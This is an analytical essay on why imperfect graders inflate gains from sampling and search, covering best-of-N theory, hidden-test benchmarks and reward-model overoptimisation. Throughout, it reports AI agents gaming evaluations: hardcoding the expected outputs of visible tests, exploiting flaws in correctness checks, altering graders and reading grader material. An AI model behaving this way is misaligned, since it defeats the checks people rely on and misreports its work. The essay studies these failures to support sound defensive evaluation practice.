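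Finally, the benchmark must have room for improvement, and the score alone doesn't show how much. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended at about 66% and 67%, but only TerminalBench was clearly still rising. How failed runs ended is a better indicator. With verdicts, 39% of failed TerminalBench runs had used all their tokens, compared with 14% on FrontierMath, 8% on Humanity's Last Exam and 1% or less on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. The other failed runs ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. The three benchmarks where failed runs ran out of tokens most often also had the steepest gains. When nearly every failed run ends in repetition, raising the token limit will change little unless the agent also gets a new tool, better feedback or a fresh start.

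## Why an imperfect scorer can produce false gains

If N independent attempts are each correct with probability p, coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Coverage overstates what a user receives whenever the system can't recognise the correct answers. The formula can also overstate coverage itself, because tasks differ in difficulty. If p is 0.4 on half the tasks and zero on the other half, the average is 0.2. Using that average in the formula gives 89% coverage for ten attempts, but actual coverage is just under 50%.

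How much of the coverage turns into correct final answers depends on how the system chooses among the answers it generates. A checker that accepts or rejects each answer caps the true score, while a scorer that ranks the answers can make the true score decline. The proxy score can keep rising in both cases.

### The ceiling on accept-or-reject checking

Suppose the team with the date parser samples patches until one passes the visible tests. Each patch has a 20% chance of being correct and passing, a 5% chance of being wrong and passing, and a 75% chance of failing. The chance that at least one of N patches passes is 1 − 0.75^N.

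| Patches allowed | Runs that end with a passing patch | Runs that end with a correct patch | Runs that end with a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 76.3% | 61.0% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 94.4% | 75.5% | 18.9% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 79.7% | 19.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 20% |

If g is the chance that a sample is correct and passes the tests, and f is the chance that it is wrong and passes, the ceiling is g/(g + f). In this example, it is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. More sampling can't raise it, because each passing patch has the same 80% chance of being correct, no matter how many patches came before it. A team that looked only at the tests would report a success rate of 94% after ten patches, which is 19 points too high.

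*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that resampling may never bring a weaker model up to a stronger model's first-attempt accuracy. If a stronger model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, the model in this example can't match it with any number of samples. The paper reports such cases among weaker models on short programming tasks.

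They regard correct answers that the checker rejects as a smaller problem, because further sampling can make up for them. That is true if the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with a proof checker. If it sometimes accepts wrong answers, rejecting correct ones also lowers the ceiling. If the tests in the example rejected half of the correct patches, g would fall to 0.10 and the ceiling to 67%.

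### When wrong answers have a cost

A wrong patch that passes can do more harm than no patch. If a correct patch is worth 1 and a wrong patch that passes is worth −L, the expected value of allowing N patches in the example is (1 − 0.75^N)(0.8 − 0.2L).

If L is below 4, every extra patch adds value to this expression, so the team should continue until one passes. If L is above 4, it should not start. No intermediate N is best. This remains true with a charge for each patch if the team pays only for the patches it generates before one passes, because after any number of failures, the next patch has the same chances and the same price as the first.

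The best number of attempts is finite when tasks vary in difficulty and nobody knows in advance which are hard. Each failure is evidence that the task is hard, and on a hard task a passing answer is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values estimated from a small Llama model's results on a programming benchmark. Easy tasks make up 58% of the set. The model answers them correctly 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The checker accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones.

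After one rejection, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. After two, it is 97%. With L = 1, the model gives these results:

| Attempts allowed | Correct | False positive | No answer | Value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.449 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.472 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 0.461 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.434 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 0.432 |

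The best limit is two attempts, and unlimited attempts are worth less than a single attempt. Accuracy rises all the way down the table, but value falls after the second attempt because later attempts mostly replace "no answer" with a wrong answer on hard tasks. If the penalty for a false positive is twice the value of a correct answer, the best limit is one attempt, and at ten times the value it is zero. If the penalty is less than about 0.6 times the value, the system should continue until an answer passes.

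### Ranking answers by score

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring answer, so a wrong answer can replace a correct one if it scores higher. If a system instead accepts or rejects each answer and stops at the first one it accepts, a later answer can't replace a correct one it has already accepted.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored wrong one. The system succeeds if the correct one scores higher. If each sample has probability p of being correct, about Np of the N samples are correct and about N(1 − p) are wrong.

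With two samples, the scorer matters only if one is correct and the other is wrong. If the correct one scores higher in a share q of such pairs, accuracy rises from p to p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1). The second sample therefore helps if q is above one half. With many samples, typical scores matter much less than extreme ones, and the winner depends on which group has more answers with exceptionally high scores. The two conditions are separate, which gives four patterns:

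| In a random pair, which usually scores higher? | Which has the higher extreme scores? | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises steadily |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls steadily |

Yano and colleagues call the third pattern reward hacking. It is the easiest to miss because a test with only a few samples shows the initial rise in performance but not the later fall.

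If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the means decide the early trend and the standard deviations decide the later one. The highest of m draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m) when m is large, where ln is the natural logarithm. A wider curve therefore overtakes a narrower one eventually, even if it starts from a lower mean. Setting the two maxima equal, and ignoring the difference in size between the groups, gives the crossover scale

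n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where c stands for correct answers and w for wrong ones.

Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Then n* = exp(1/0.18), or about 259. This estimate is very sensitive to the spread of the wrong answers' scores. It rises to about 270,000 if their standard deviation is 1.2 and falls to about 7 if it is 1.5.

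n* is not the number of samples that gives the highest accuracy. When the two top scores are typically equal, the correct answer wins only about half the time, so if accuracy was ever well above 50%, it must have peaked earlier. The formula for the maximum is also too high at ordinary sample sizes. It puts both top scores at 4.3 when N is 259, but if half of the samples are correct, the averages are nearer 3.6 for correct answers and 3.4 for wrong ones.

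Calculated directly for this example with p = 0.5, accuracy starts at 50%, peaks at about 71% near 15 samples, and falls to about 64% at n* = 259. It returns to 50% only after more than 3,000 samples. Yano and colleagues report that n* matched the peak well in their simulations, but here it is about 17 times too large.

An imperfect scorer makes accuracy improve more slowly, even when accuracy never falls. With perfect selection, doubling the number of sampled answers squares the chance of failure, so 10% becomes 1%. If scores are normally distributed and more spread out for correct answers than for wrong ones, each doubling removes only a roughly constant fraction of the failures. That fraction is a little under 40% when the two groups have equal means and the correct answers' standard deviation is 1.3 times that of the wrong ones.

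### Real scorers and a rule for stopping early

To test the theory on real scores, Yano and colleagues used the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had published for their study of coverage. The set covers 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored the answers, and the researchers simulated best-of-N 1,000 times, each time drawing N of the 10,000 answers.

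Correct answers had a higher mean score than wrong answers in all 18 combinations of reward model and data, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Problem by problem, 71% of cases had both features, so the theory predicts that accuracy in those cases will eventually fall.

Most of that decline lies beyond the range they tested. For all four reward models with published figures, accuracy over the whole set was still rising at 8,192 samples. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, for example, accuracy rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. On the subset the researchers classed as reward hacking, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. If they chose those cases because accuracy fell, that selection explains part of the steep drop. Still, the two results show that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on many individual problems falls sharply.

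Their early-stopping rule tries to detect such problems without knowing which answers are correct. As samples arrive, a program fits two overlapping bell curves to their scores and treats the curve with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the lower curve is wider, the program calculates n* and stops after that many samples, with a minimum of 32.

With a maximum of 8,192 samples, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the compute for the four reward models, while overall accuracy changed by −0.1 to +0.7 points. On the reward-hacking cases, the rule recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With the Skywork model, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still far below the 15.7% at 32 samples. One likely reason is that n* comes after the peak, as in the worked example.

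The rule can also misclassify wrong answers as correct. In 11% of cases, the wrong answers had the higher mean score. This error does harm only if the correct answers also have the wider spread, because the rule stops before a late recovery. This happened in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the two means to differ by at least one point reduces that to 0.4%, but the rule then detects fewer of the cases it is meant to detect.

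### A curve for the rise and fall

Many answers are not simply right or wrong, so a theory of selection also needs a version for quality on a continuous scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured one using a large reward model in place of human graders. Its scores counted as the true score. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used those as the proxy. For best-of-N, the true score followed

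R = d(a − bd),

where R is the gain over a single ordinary answer, and a and b are constants fitted to the data.

The quantity d measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the distribution of selected answers from that of ordinary ones. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, using the natural logarithm. This formula is exact if no two answers are ever the same, and an upper limit otherwise. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, selection changes nothing and the divergence is zero, but the formula gives 1.4 for ten samples.

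The term ad is the gain from choosing answers that the scorer rates highly, and bd² is the loss from reaching answers whose high ratings are less reliable. Because the loss grows with the square of d, it eventually overtakes the gain. The true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b.

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the curve looks like this:

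| N | d | True score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples, and the later decline is slow because d grows slowly with N. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 samples could easily mistake this curve for a plateau. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

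Gao and colleagues connect the constants to two kinds of error, one of which is random noise in the scores. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, the share of the proxy gain that is real equals the variance of the true score divided by the total variance. If the true score and the noise have equal variance, half the gain is real. Such noise exaggerates a gain but never reverses it. Yano and colleagues' data break the independence assumption because the scores of wrong answers are more widely spread, so the noise depends on whether the answer is correct.

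The other error appears when the selected answers are unlike those in the scorer's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data. The scorer learns to reward length, and best-of-N selects answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues think this accounts for most of b, which fell steadily as they used larger reward models.

They chose the formula because it fitted their data, rather than deriving it from theory. It did pass a demanding test: chosen using results for up to 1,000 samples, it then predicted the true score for up to 60,000. But the models were from the GPT-3 family, and the "true" score came from another reward model, whose errors may resemble those of the proxies. Any error they share would register as quality in the experiment.

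More training data for the scorer raises the peak true score, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, training scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selecting from up to 8,192 answers. The peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by about 40%. The exact form is uncertain because a curve in log M fitted the smallest scorer's results almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

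In their mathematical model, limited data need not cause a decline. An ideal scorer rates each answer at its expected true quality given the available comparisons, and its scores stay close to the average when there is little evidence. Selecting more strongly on these scores never lowers the expected true score, which levels off once the information in the comparisons is used up.

### Guarantees for best-of-N and their limits

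A scorer can be accurate on average and still fail in best-of-N selection when N is large. Suppose it scores every answer perfectly except for one in 10,000, which is worthless but scores 1.0. Its root-mean-square error across all answers is only 0.01. But the best genuine answers score 0.9, so best-of-N picks a worthless answer whenever one appears in the sample. The chance of that is 1% with 100 samples, 63% with 10,000, and 99% with 50,000.

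Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general form of this tradeoff. Up to a constant factor, and once N is large enough, the expected shortfall of best-of-N against a better system is at most

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/N + √N · ε.

R_max is the highest possible score, and ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary answers. C measures how much more often the better system gives its answers than the model gives those same answers, so it is large when the model rarely produces good ones. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second grows because the sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the scorer badly misjudges.

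Balancing the two terms gives a best N, but it depends on C and ε, which vary by prompt and which users rarely know. Even with the best N, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε. Ignoring the other factors, an ε of 0.01 would mean a shortfall of about 0.046 instead of 0.01.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N does as badly as these bounds allow, apart from logarithmic factors. These worst cases show that a decline can happen, but not that it happens with every scorer. Under a stricter condition, in which no answer is much more common from the better system than from the model, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the best possible rate.

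They propose an alternative that limits how strongly any score can affect the choice. The method sets a threshold from the scores of a first batch of answers, then draws new answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A setting, β, caps how much more likely any answer can become than under ordinary sampling. In the example of the worthless answers, this cap stops a rare mistake from being chosen every time it appears.

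With β fixed, the accuracy this method guarantees doesn't drop as N grows. Actual accuracy can still fall, but not below the guaranteed level. On GSM-8K, with an open reward model as the scorer, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method kept its gains. The user still has to choose β, and its ideal value depends on the same unknowns, C and ε.

### Where agents break the assumptions

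These results all assume that the samples are independent and that the scorer stays the same. When an agent reads a test failure and revises its patch, its attempts are no longer independent, and the chances g and f change during the run.

The values of g and f can move in either direction. In the patch example, if feedback from a failed first attempt raises g from 0.20 to 0.40 and leaves f at 0.05, the share of runs that end correctly with unlimited attempts rises from 80% to 87%. If the agent instead learns from the failed attempt to write patches that satisfy the visible tests without fixing the bug, so that g stays at 0.20 and f rises to 0.20, the share falls to 57.5%. Both agents would pass the visible tests in every run, and in fewer attempts on average than with independent samples.

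The link between N and d also fails when an agent revises its answer repeatedly. Independent samples stay close to the model's ordinary answers, so the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Revisions can move much further in a few steps, because each one starts from the last. Gao and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained a model against the proxy by reinforcement learning, where the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. But the true score peaked higher than with best-of-N, so optimising step by step is not always worse. This comparison is only suggestive, because training changes the model's parameters and an agent's revisions don't.

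An agent may also be able to influence the scorer. It might edit the tests if it has access to the project's files, or persuade an AI judge if it can talk to one. Gao and colleagues left out such manipulation because their models were too weak to attempt it, and they warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate the scorer.

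## Executable checks and hidden tests

Executable checks can fail in extreme ways, such as when an agent rewrites the tests it has to pass, and in less obvious ways. A larger inference budget makes each kind of failure more likely because a longer run gives the agent more chances to pass the check without doing the task.

### What a passing check establishes

Running a program on a test input shows only what it does with that input. Suppose a patch for a date parser accepts 29 February in every year divisible by four. It passes a test that uses 2024 but wrongly accepts 29 February 1900, which was not a leap year. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, 100 randomly chosen inputs will miss it 37% of the time. Real tests are not random, so even a very large suite can miss a fault in a case its author did not foresee.

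A proof checker comes closest to a perfect grader, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. A misstated theorem can be trivially true. For example, any claim about every whole number that is both above five and below three is true because there are no such numbers, so a checker will accept a proof of it.

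A program's running time is measured on one machine, with one set of inputs, at one moment, and it does not show that the program did the required work. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common false speedups on a set of GPU programming tasks, including programs that call existing library code instead of replacing it and programs that compute nothing. Calculating the minimum possible running time exposes some of these. For example, if a task requires reading eight gigabytes from memory that delivers two terabytes a second, no correct solution can finish in under four milliseconds.

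Any of these tests can also give misleading results if the model has access to the answers. At the AI company Poolside, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over one weekend of training, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that they became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump. The task environments still contained each project's history, the same flaw that Sun and colleagues corrected in their study of effort settings.

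### Rerunning accepted answers on larger test suites

HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python exercises whose original tests cover few inputs. Other researchers later wrote much larger test suites for both. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the checker and the larger suites as the true score. They collected at least 200 answers per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from several model families, kept those that passed the original tests, and reran them on the larger suites.

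Weaker models had more false positives. The share of accepted answers that were correct rose almost linearly with a model's single-attempt accuracy. For several models, this share (their acceptance ceiling) was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

The researchers read ten of the false positives. One task was to find the positive numbers in a list, and the model's program turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. Other programs mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. A few failures were debatable because the task description did not specify whether an empty list should produce an error.

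Stroebl and colleagues replayed 200 answers per HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders to find the best number of attempts. A correct answer earned one point and a false positive lost a fixed number of points. With a penalty of four, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the main comparison. It was often below ten at other penalties, and it was zero when the penalty was high enough. In the Code Llama and Command families, however, false positives rose much more slowly with extra attempts, so a low penalty justified many more attempts. The researchers found no explanation for the difference.

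These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the tasks are short functions, but the problem persists. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches by recent agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software issues. Maintainers can reject working code for its style, so this is not a false-positive rate, but it does mean that passing the tests was often not enough to make a patch acceptable. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, by the makers of GSO, a benchmark on speeding up software, describes a growing number of agents that exploit the evaluation or tailor their code to its tests.

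### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) is a larger experiment that built hidden tests into the benchmark from the start. Its 30 programming tasks range from a JSON parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run without limit. The researchers then score the result on an average of 93 hidden tests.

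The two suites differ in kind. Each visible test covers one feature, while the hidden tests combine features the way a real user would. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A hidden test might use a single query that does all three. The reference solution passes both suites, so full marks are possible. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

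Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

The study included about 2,000 trials with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent tested with several other models. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent for a new version of the software and used the visible tests to decide what to keep.

Nearly every combination ended close to full marks on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished strong models from weak ones. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely and were lower for weaker models, the same pattern Stroebl and colleagues had found in short functions.

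The gap was also larger on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size according to the abstract, or 27 according to the main text. The average gap grew too. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and tasks such as writing a kernel and writing a parser differ in much more than length.

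Longer searches did not remove the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew in later steps, while the 90th-percentile gap stayed high throughout. The search method had a less consistent effect. Codex had its largest gap when the search always kept the version with the best visible score, while OpenCode had its largest with a method that explores several branches.

In one C compiler run, the agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line program that stored the expected results for the visible tests and compiled nothing. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected it for its higher visible score, so continuing the search lowered the hidden-test score.

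The gap between visible and hidden test scores can grow even as the software improves. If a program goes from passing 60% to 100% of the visible tests and from 50% to 70% of the hidden ones, the gap triples. To find out whether more search helps, it is therefore better to plot the hidden score itself.

The same caution applies to an earlier study that Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues reprint in their appendix, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. Agents tried to speed up 43 GPU programs over 100 steps. The share of tasks with a gain on the visible measure and none on the hidden one rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. A task can enter this group only after the agent finds some visible gain, so part of the rise may come from tasks where the agent had found nothing by step 10. Also, the visible measure was the speed of one component in isolation, while the hidden one was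 the speed of training a whole model. Doubling the speed of a component that takes up 1% of training time saves only 0.5% overall. Measurement noise could easily hide that saving, and the study would then count a real improvement as reward hacking.

### Reward hacking or incomplete work

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, because a program built honestly to the specification should pass both suites. Storing the answers to the visible tests clearly qualifies, but they found few such deliberate exploits when they inspected the generated programs. The most common failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns that came from a join. They say this failure was not deliberate.

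Ordinary bugs would also produce a gap, because the hidden tests are harder. If each feature works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a program passes 95% of single-feature tests and 81% (0.95⁴) of tests that need four features at once, which is a 14-point gap without any shortcut.

The paper's case study has a gap of about that size. Claude Opus 4.6 had built a C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted invalid ones, and 61 of the 299 hidden tests check whether the compiler rejects them. The researchers take the result as evidence that human-guided work is also prone to reward hacking. But the compiler was never optimised against SpecBench's visible tests, so it cannot have gamed them. A simpler reading is that nobody had tested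 or finished the part that rejects invalid programs.

If the agents only lacked the right feedback, better visible tests should close the gap. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. This suggests that the agent could do the database work when the visible tests required it. Where the gap barely changed, the work was probably too hard.

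A control run with the same agent, specification and budget, but no visible tests, would separate the explanations better. If the hidden score is about the same and the visible score is much lower, then access to the visible tests did little except raise the visible score. If both scores fall, the tests were helping the agent build better software, and the remaining gap between visible and hidden scores is mostly unfinished work. The distinction matters little for deciding whether to accept the program, since it fails in use either way. It does matter for deciding what to do next, because a larger budget might let an agent finish incomplete work, while an agent that stores answers would just store more of them.

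### Longer chains of tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures shortcuts directly instead of inferring them from a gap. The benchmark gives an agent office-like technical work, such as cleaning data or searching logs, and records every command and file access. A program flags runs in which the agent read material meant for the grader, altered the evaluation, or invented a result to skip a step. Across 13 models, all older than today's leading ones, the share of flagged runs ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

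Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, in which each task needs the previous one's output. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Some increase is inevitable because a longer chain offers more opportunities for an exploit. If every task had the same 1.7% risk, 8% of five-task chains would contain an exploit, close to the reported average of 8.1%.

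A constant risk would not produce the jump at five steps, which Thaman attributes to a change in how the work is checked. In each family of tasks, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. The agent can verify its own work on the earlier steps. Chains of five therefore differ from chains of four in both length and kind of task, and we cannot tell from the experiment which difference matters. Putting the hidden check at step two in some chains and omitting it from others would help separate the two effects.

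The samples are also small. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so its rate at any length must be a multiple of 20%. The 13 models together attempted 65 chains of each length, and 8.1% of 65 is not a whole number. The general direction of the results is more believable than the exact figures.

In another comparison, harder versions of the tasks kept the same opportunities for shortcuts but took more work to solve properly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including the two that had been at zero. Shortcuts seem to become more attractive as the proper solution gets longer. However, none of these comparisons changed the reasoning budget for a fixed task, so they do not show that more reasoning makes a model cheat.

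### Gains that shrank on rechecking

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's calculations on a GPU. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 401* that the company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, the standard software. A reader who examined the kernels found that some were bogus. Sakana AI apologised and confirmed, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in some cases.

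That September, the company's researchers published a more robust benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from the public KernelBench set and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. More than three quarters of the apparent improvement over PyTorch therefore came from including the flawed tasks, where some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Because this was a new run, the figures do not correct the February claim. The new benchmark tests each kernel on several inputs and starting states and times it in more than one way.

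METR found the same kind of behaviour in leading models in June 2025. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, the original report found unusually high rates of reward hacking on METR's research engineering tasks, especially by OpenAI's o3. METR had caught many cases by reading the models' reasoning, and its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) concludes that the models knew the cheating was unwanted.

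How an evaluator counts flagged runs can decide the result. METR measures a model's time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours when flagged runs counted as failures, 71 hours when METR excluded them, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three reliable. The scoring rule changed the estimate at least 24-fold, more than most changes in token budget could.

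### The fastest of 64 equal programs

A measured gain can be false even when nobody cheats. Suppose an agent writes 64 versions of a program, all exactly as fast as the original, times each one once, and keeps the one with the lowest time. If the timings are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 2%, the lowest of the 64 will on average be 2.34 standard deviations below the mean, so that version will appear to take about 4.7% less time than the original.

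The false gain grows with the number of versions:

| Versions tried | Apparent speedup, one timing each | Apparent speedup, average of eight timings each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 2.3% |

The values in the middle column form an almost straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the budget. The line looks just like a score curve that improves steadily as compute increases.

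If the versions differ in true speed, part of the measured gain is real. Suppose their true speeds have a standard deviation of 1%. If each of the 64 versions is timed once, the winner looks 5.2% faster but is really about 1.0% faster. If each is timed eight times, the winner looks 2.9% faster and is really about 1.9% faster. Repeated timing therefore makes the estimate more accurate and also selects a faster program.

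METR (2026) ran into this problem in July with NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models the 85.56-second record as a starting point and let each spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPU time over five days. It advised them to confirm promising versions with eight runs. Afterwards, METR did more than 40 reruns of every version that a model had claimed as progress.

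GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had appeared to make progress, but on the fresh runs their final versions were no faster than the starting point. The other four models made real gains, though smaller than their own records had suggested. Opus 4.8's speedup was about 1.5% and GPT-5.5's about 1%. GPT-5.5 had tried around 650 variants. If each timing had 2% noise and each program were timed eight times, the best of 650 equally fast programs would look 2.2% faster, more than twice GPT-5.5's real gain. NanoGPT timings may be less noisy, but choosing the fastest of many variants can easily produce an apparent gain larger than a real improvement of this size.

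Some of the confirmed speedup was still of little use. The contest's maintainer judged that changes accounting for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's were fit to merge. Some of the other changes were tuned so closely to the exact accuracy target that they would not carry over to other training runs.

The reruns also confirmed that larger budgets can help, as the newer models' gains still grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists validated results for 18 models on a related contest in which lower scores are better. Claude Fable 5 scored 3,010 after 24 hours and reached 2,726 in an 8.7-day run.

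### A procedure for testing with hidden checks

For the team with the date parser, these failures suggest four precautions when it compares one million tokens with ten million.

1. Separate the visible tests from the final ones before the first run. Someone who has not seen the agent's patches should write the final tests from the specification, and include combinations of features and inputs that the program should reject. Run them only after the agent has finished, and report the hidden score at each budget. If the team uses that score to choose between patches or prompts, the tests are no longer hidden, and it needs a new set for the final result.

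2. Isolate the grader. Run it where the agent can neither read nor change its files, and remove old fixes and stored results from the agent's workspace. In METR's NanoGPT test, a protected program ran the clock and calculated the accuracy itself, a precaution METR added after agents tried to cheat earlier versions. In Thaman's experiment, a similar set of measures cut flagged runs from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after. Isolation cannot remove answers that the model remembers from training. METR dropped a set of earlier runs because the models knew about later NanoGPT records.

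3. Rerun the winners on fresh measurements. Time the old and new programs alternately on the same machine, and leave out the timings that picked the winner. Averaging the winning time in the 64-program example with seven new ones would still leave a false gain of 0.6%. With 2% noise, the team needs about 63 runs of each program for an 80% chance of detecting a real speedup of 1%.

4. Audit a sample of the passes. Hidden tests do not catch everything: Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues note that in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark on which both Codex and Claude Code openly gamed the tests, AI judges detected gaming better than hidden tests did. For the largest gains, read every winner. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) did this with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, it reviewed the fastest kernel marked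 correct, rejected it if it gamed the task or only called PyTorch, and moved on to the next fastest.

The audit should also include a large enough sample of unflagged runs. Thaman checked 50 of them by hand and found no missed exploits, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would almost double the number of exploits in the benchmark.

The team should draw a separate sample at each budget, because the share of passing patches that are wrong may differ between budgets. Suppose 60 of the 100 patches pass at one million tokens and 70 pass at ten million. The team reads 30 passing patches from each group and finds two wrong in the first sample and eight in the second. The estimated number of correct patches is then 56 at the smaller budget and 51 at the larger one, so the apparent gain of ten disappears. With only 30 patches read from each group, the team can't establish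 that the larger budget made things worse, but it shouldn't report an improvement.

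## Reward models and AI judges as graders

The team with the date parser can test its patches by running them, but it also wants the model to explain each fix to users, and no program can check whether an explanation is clear. Suppose the team asks for 64 drafts of each explanation, has an AI judge score them, and publishes the highest-scoring draft. To find out whether more drafts help, it plots the average score of the selected drafts against the number of drafts generated.

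The judge now both chooses a draft and scores the one it chose. The curve would rise even if every draft were equally clear, as with the fastest of 64 equal programs. The team could not detect this from the scores, because they all come from the judge whose errors helped pick the winner.

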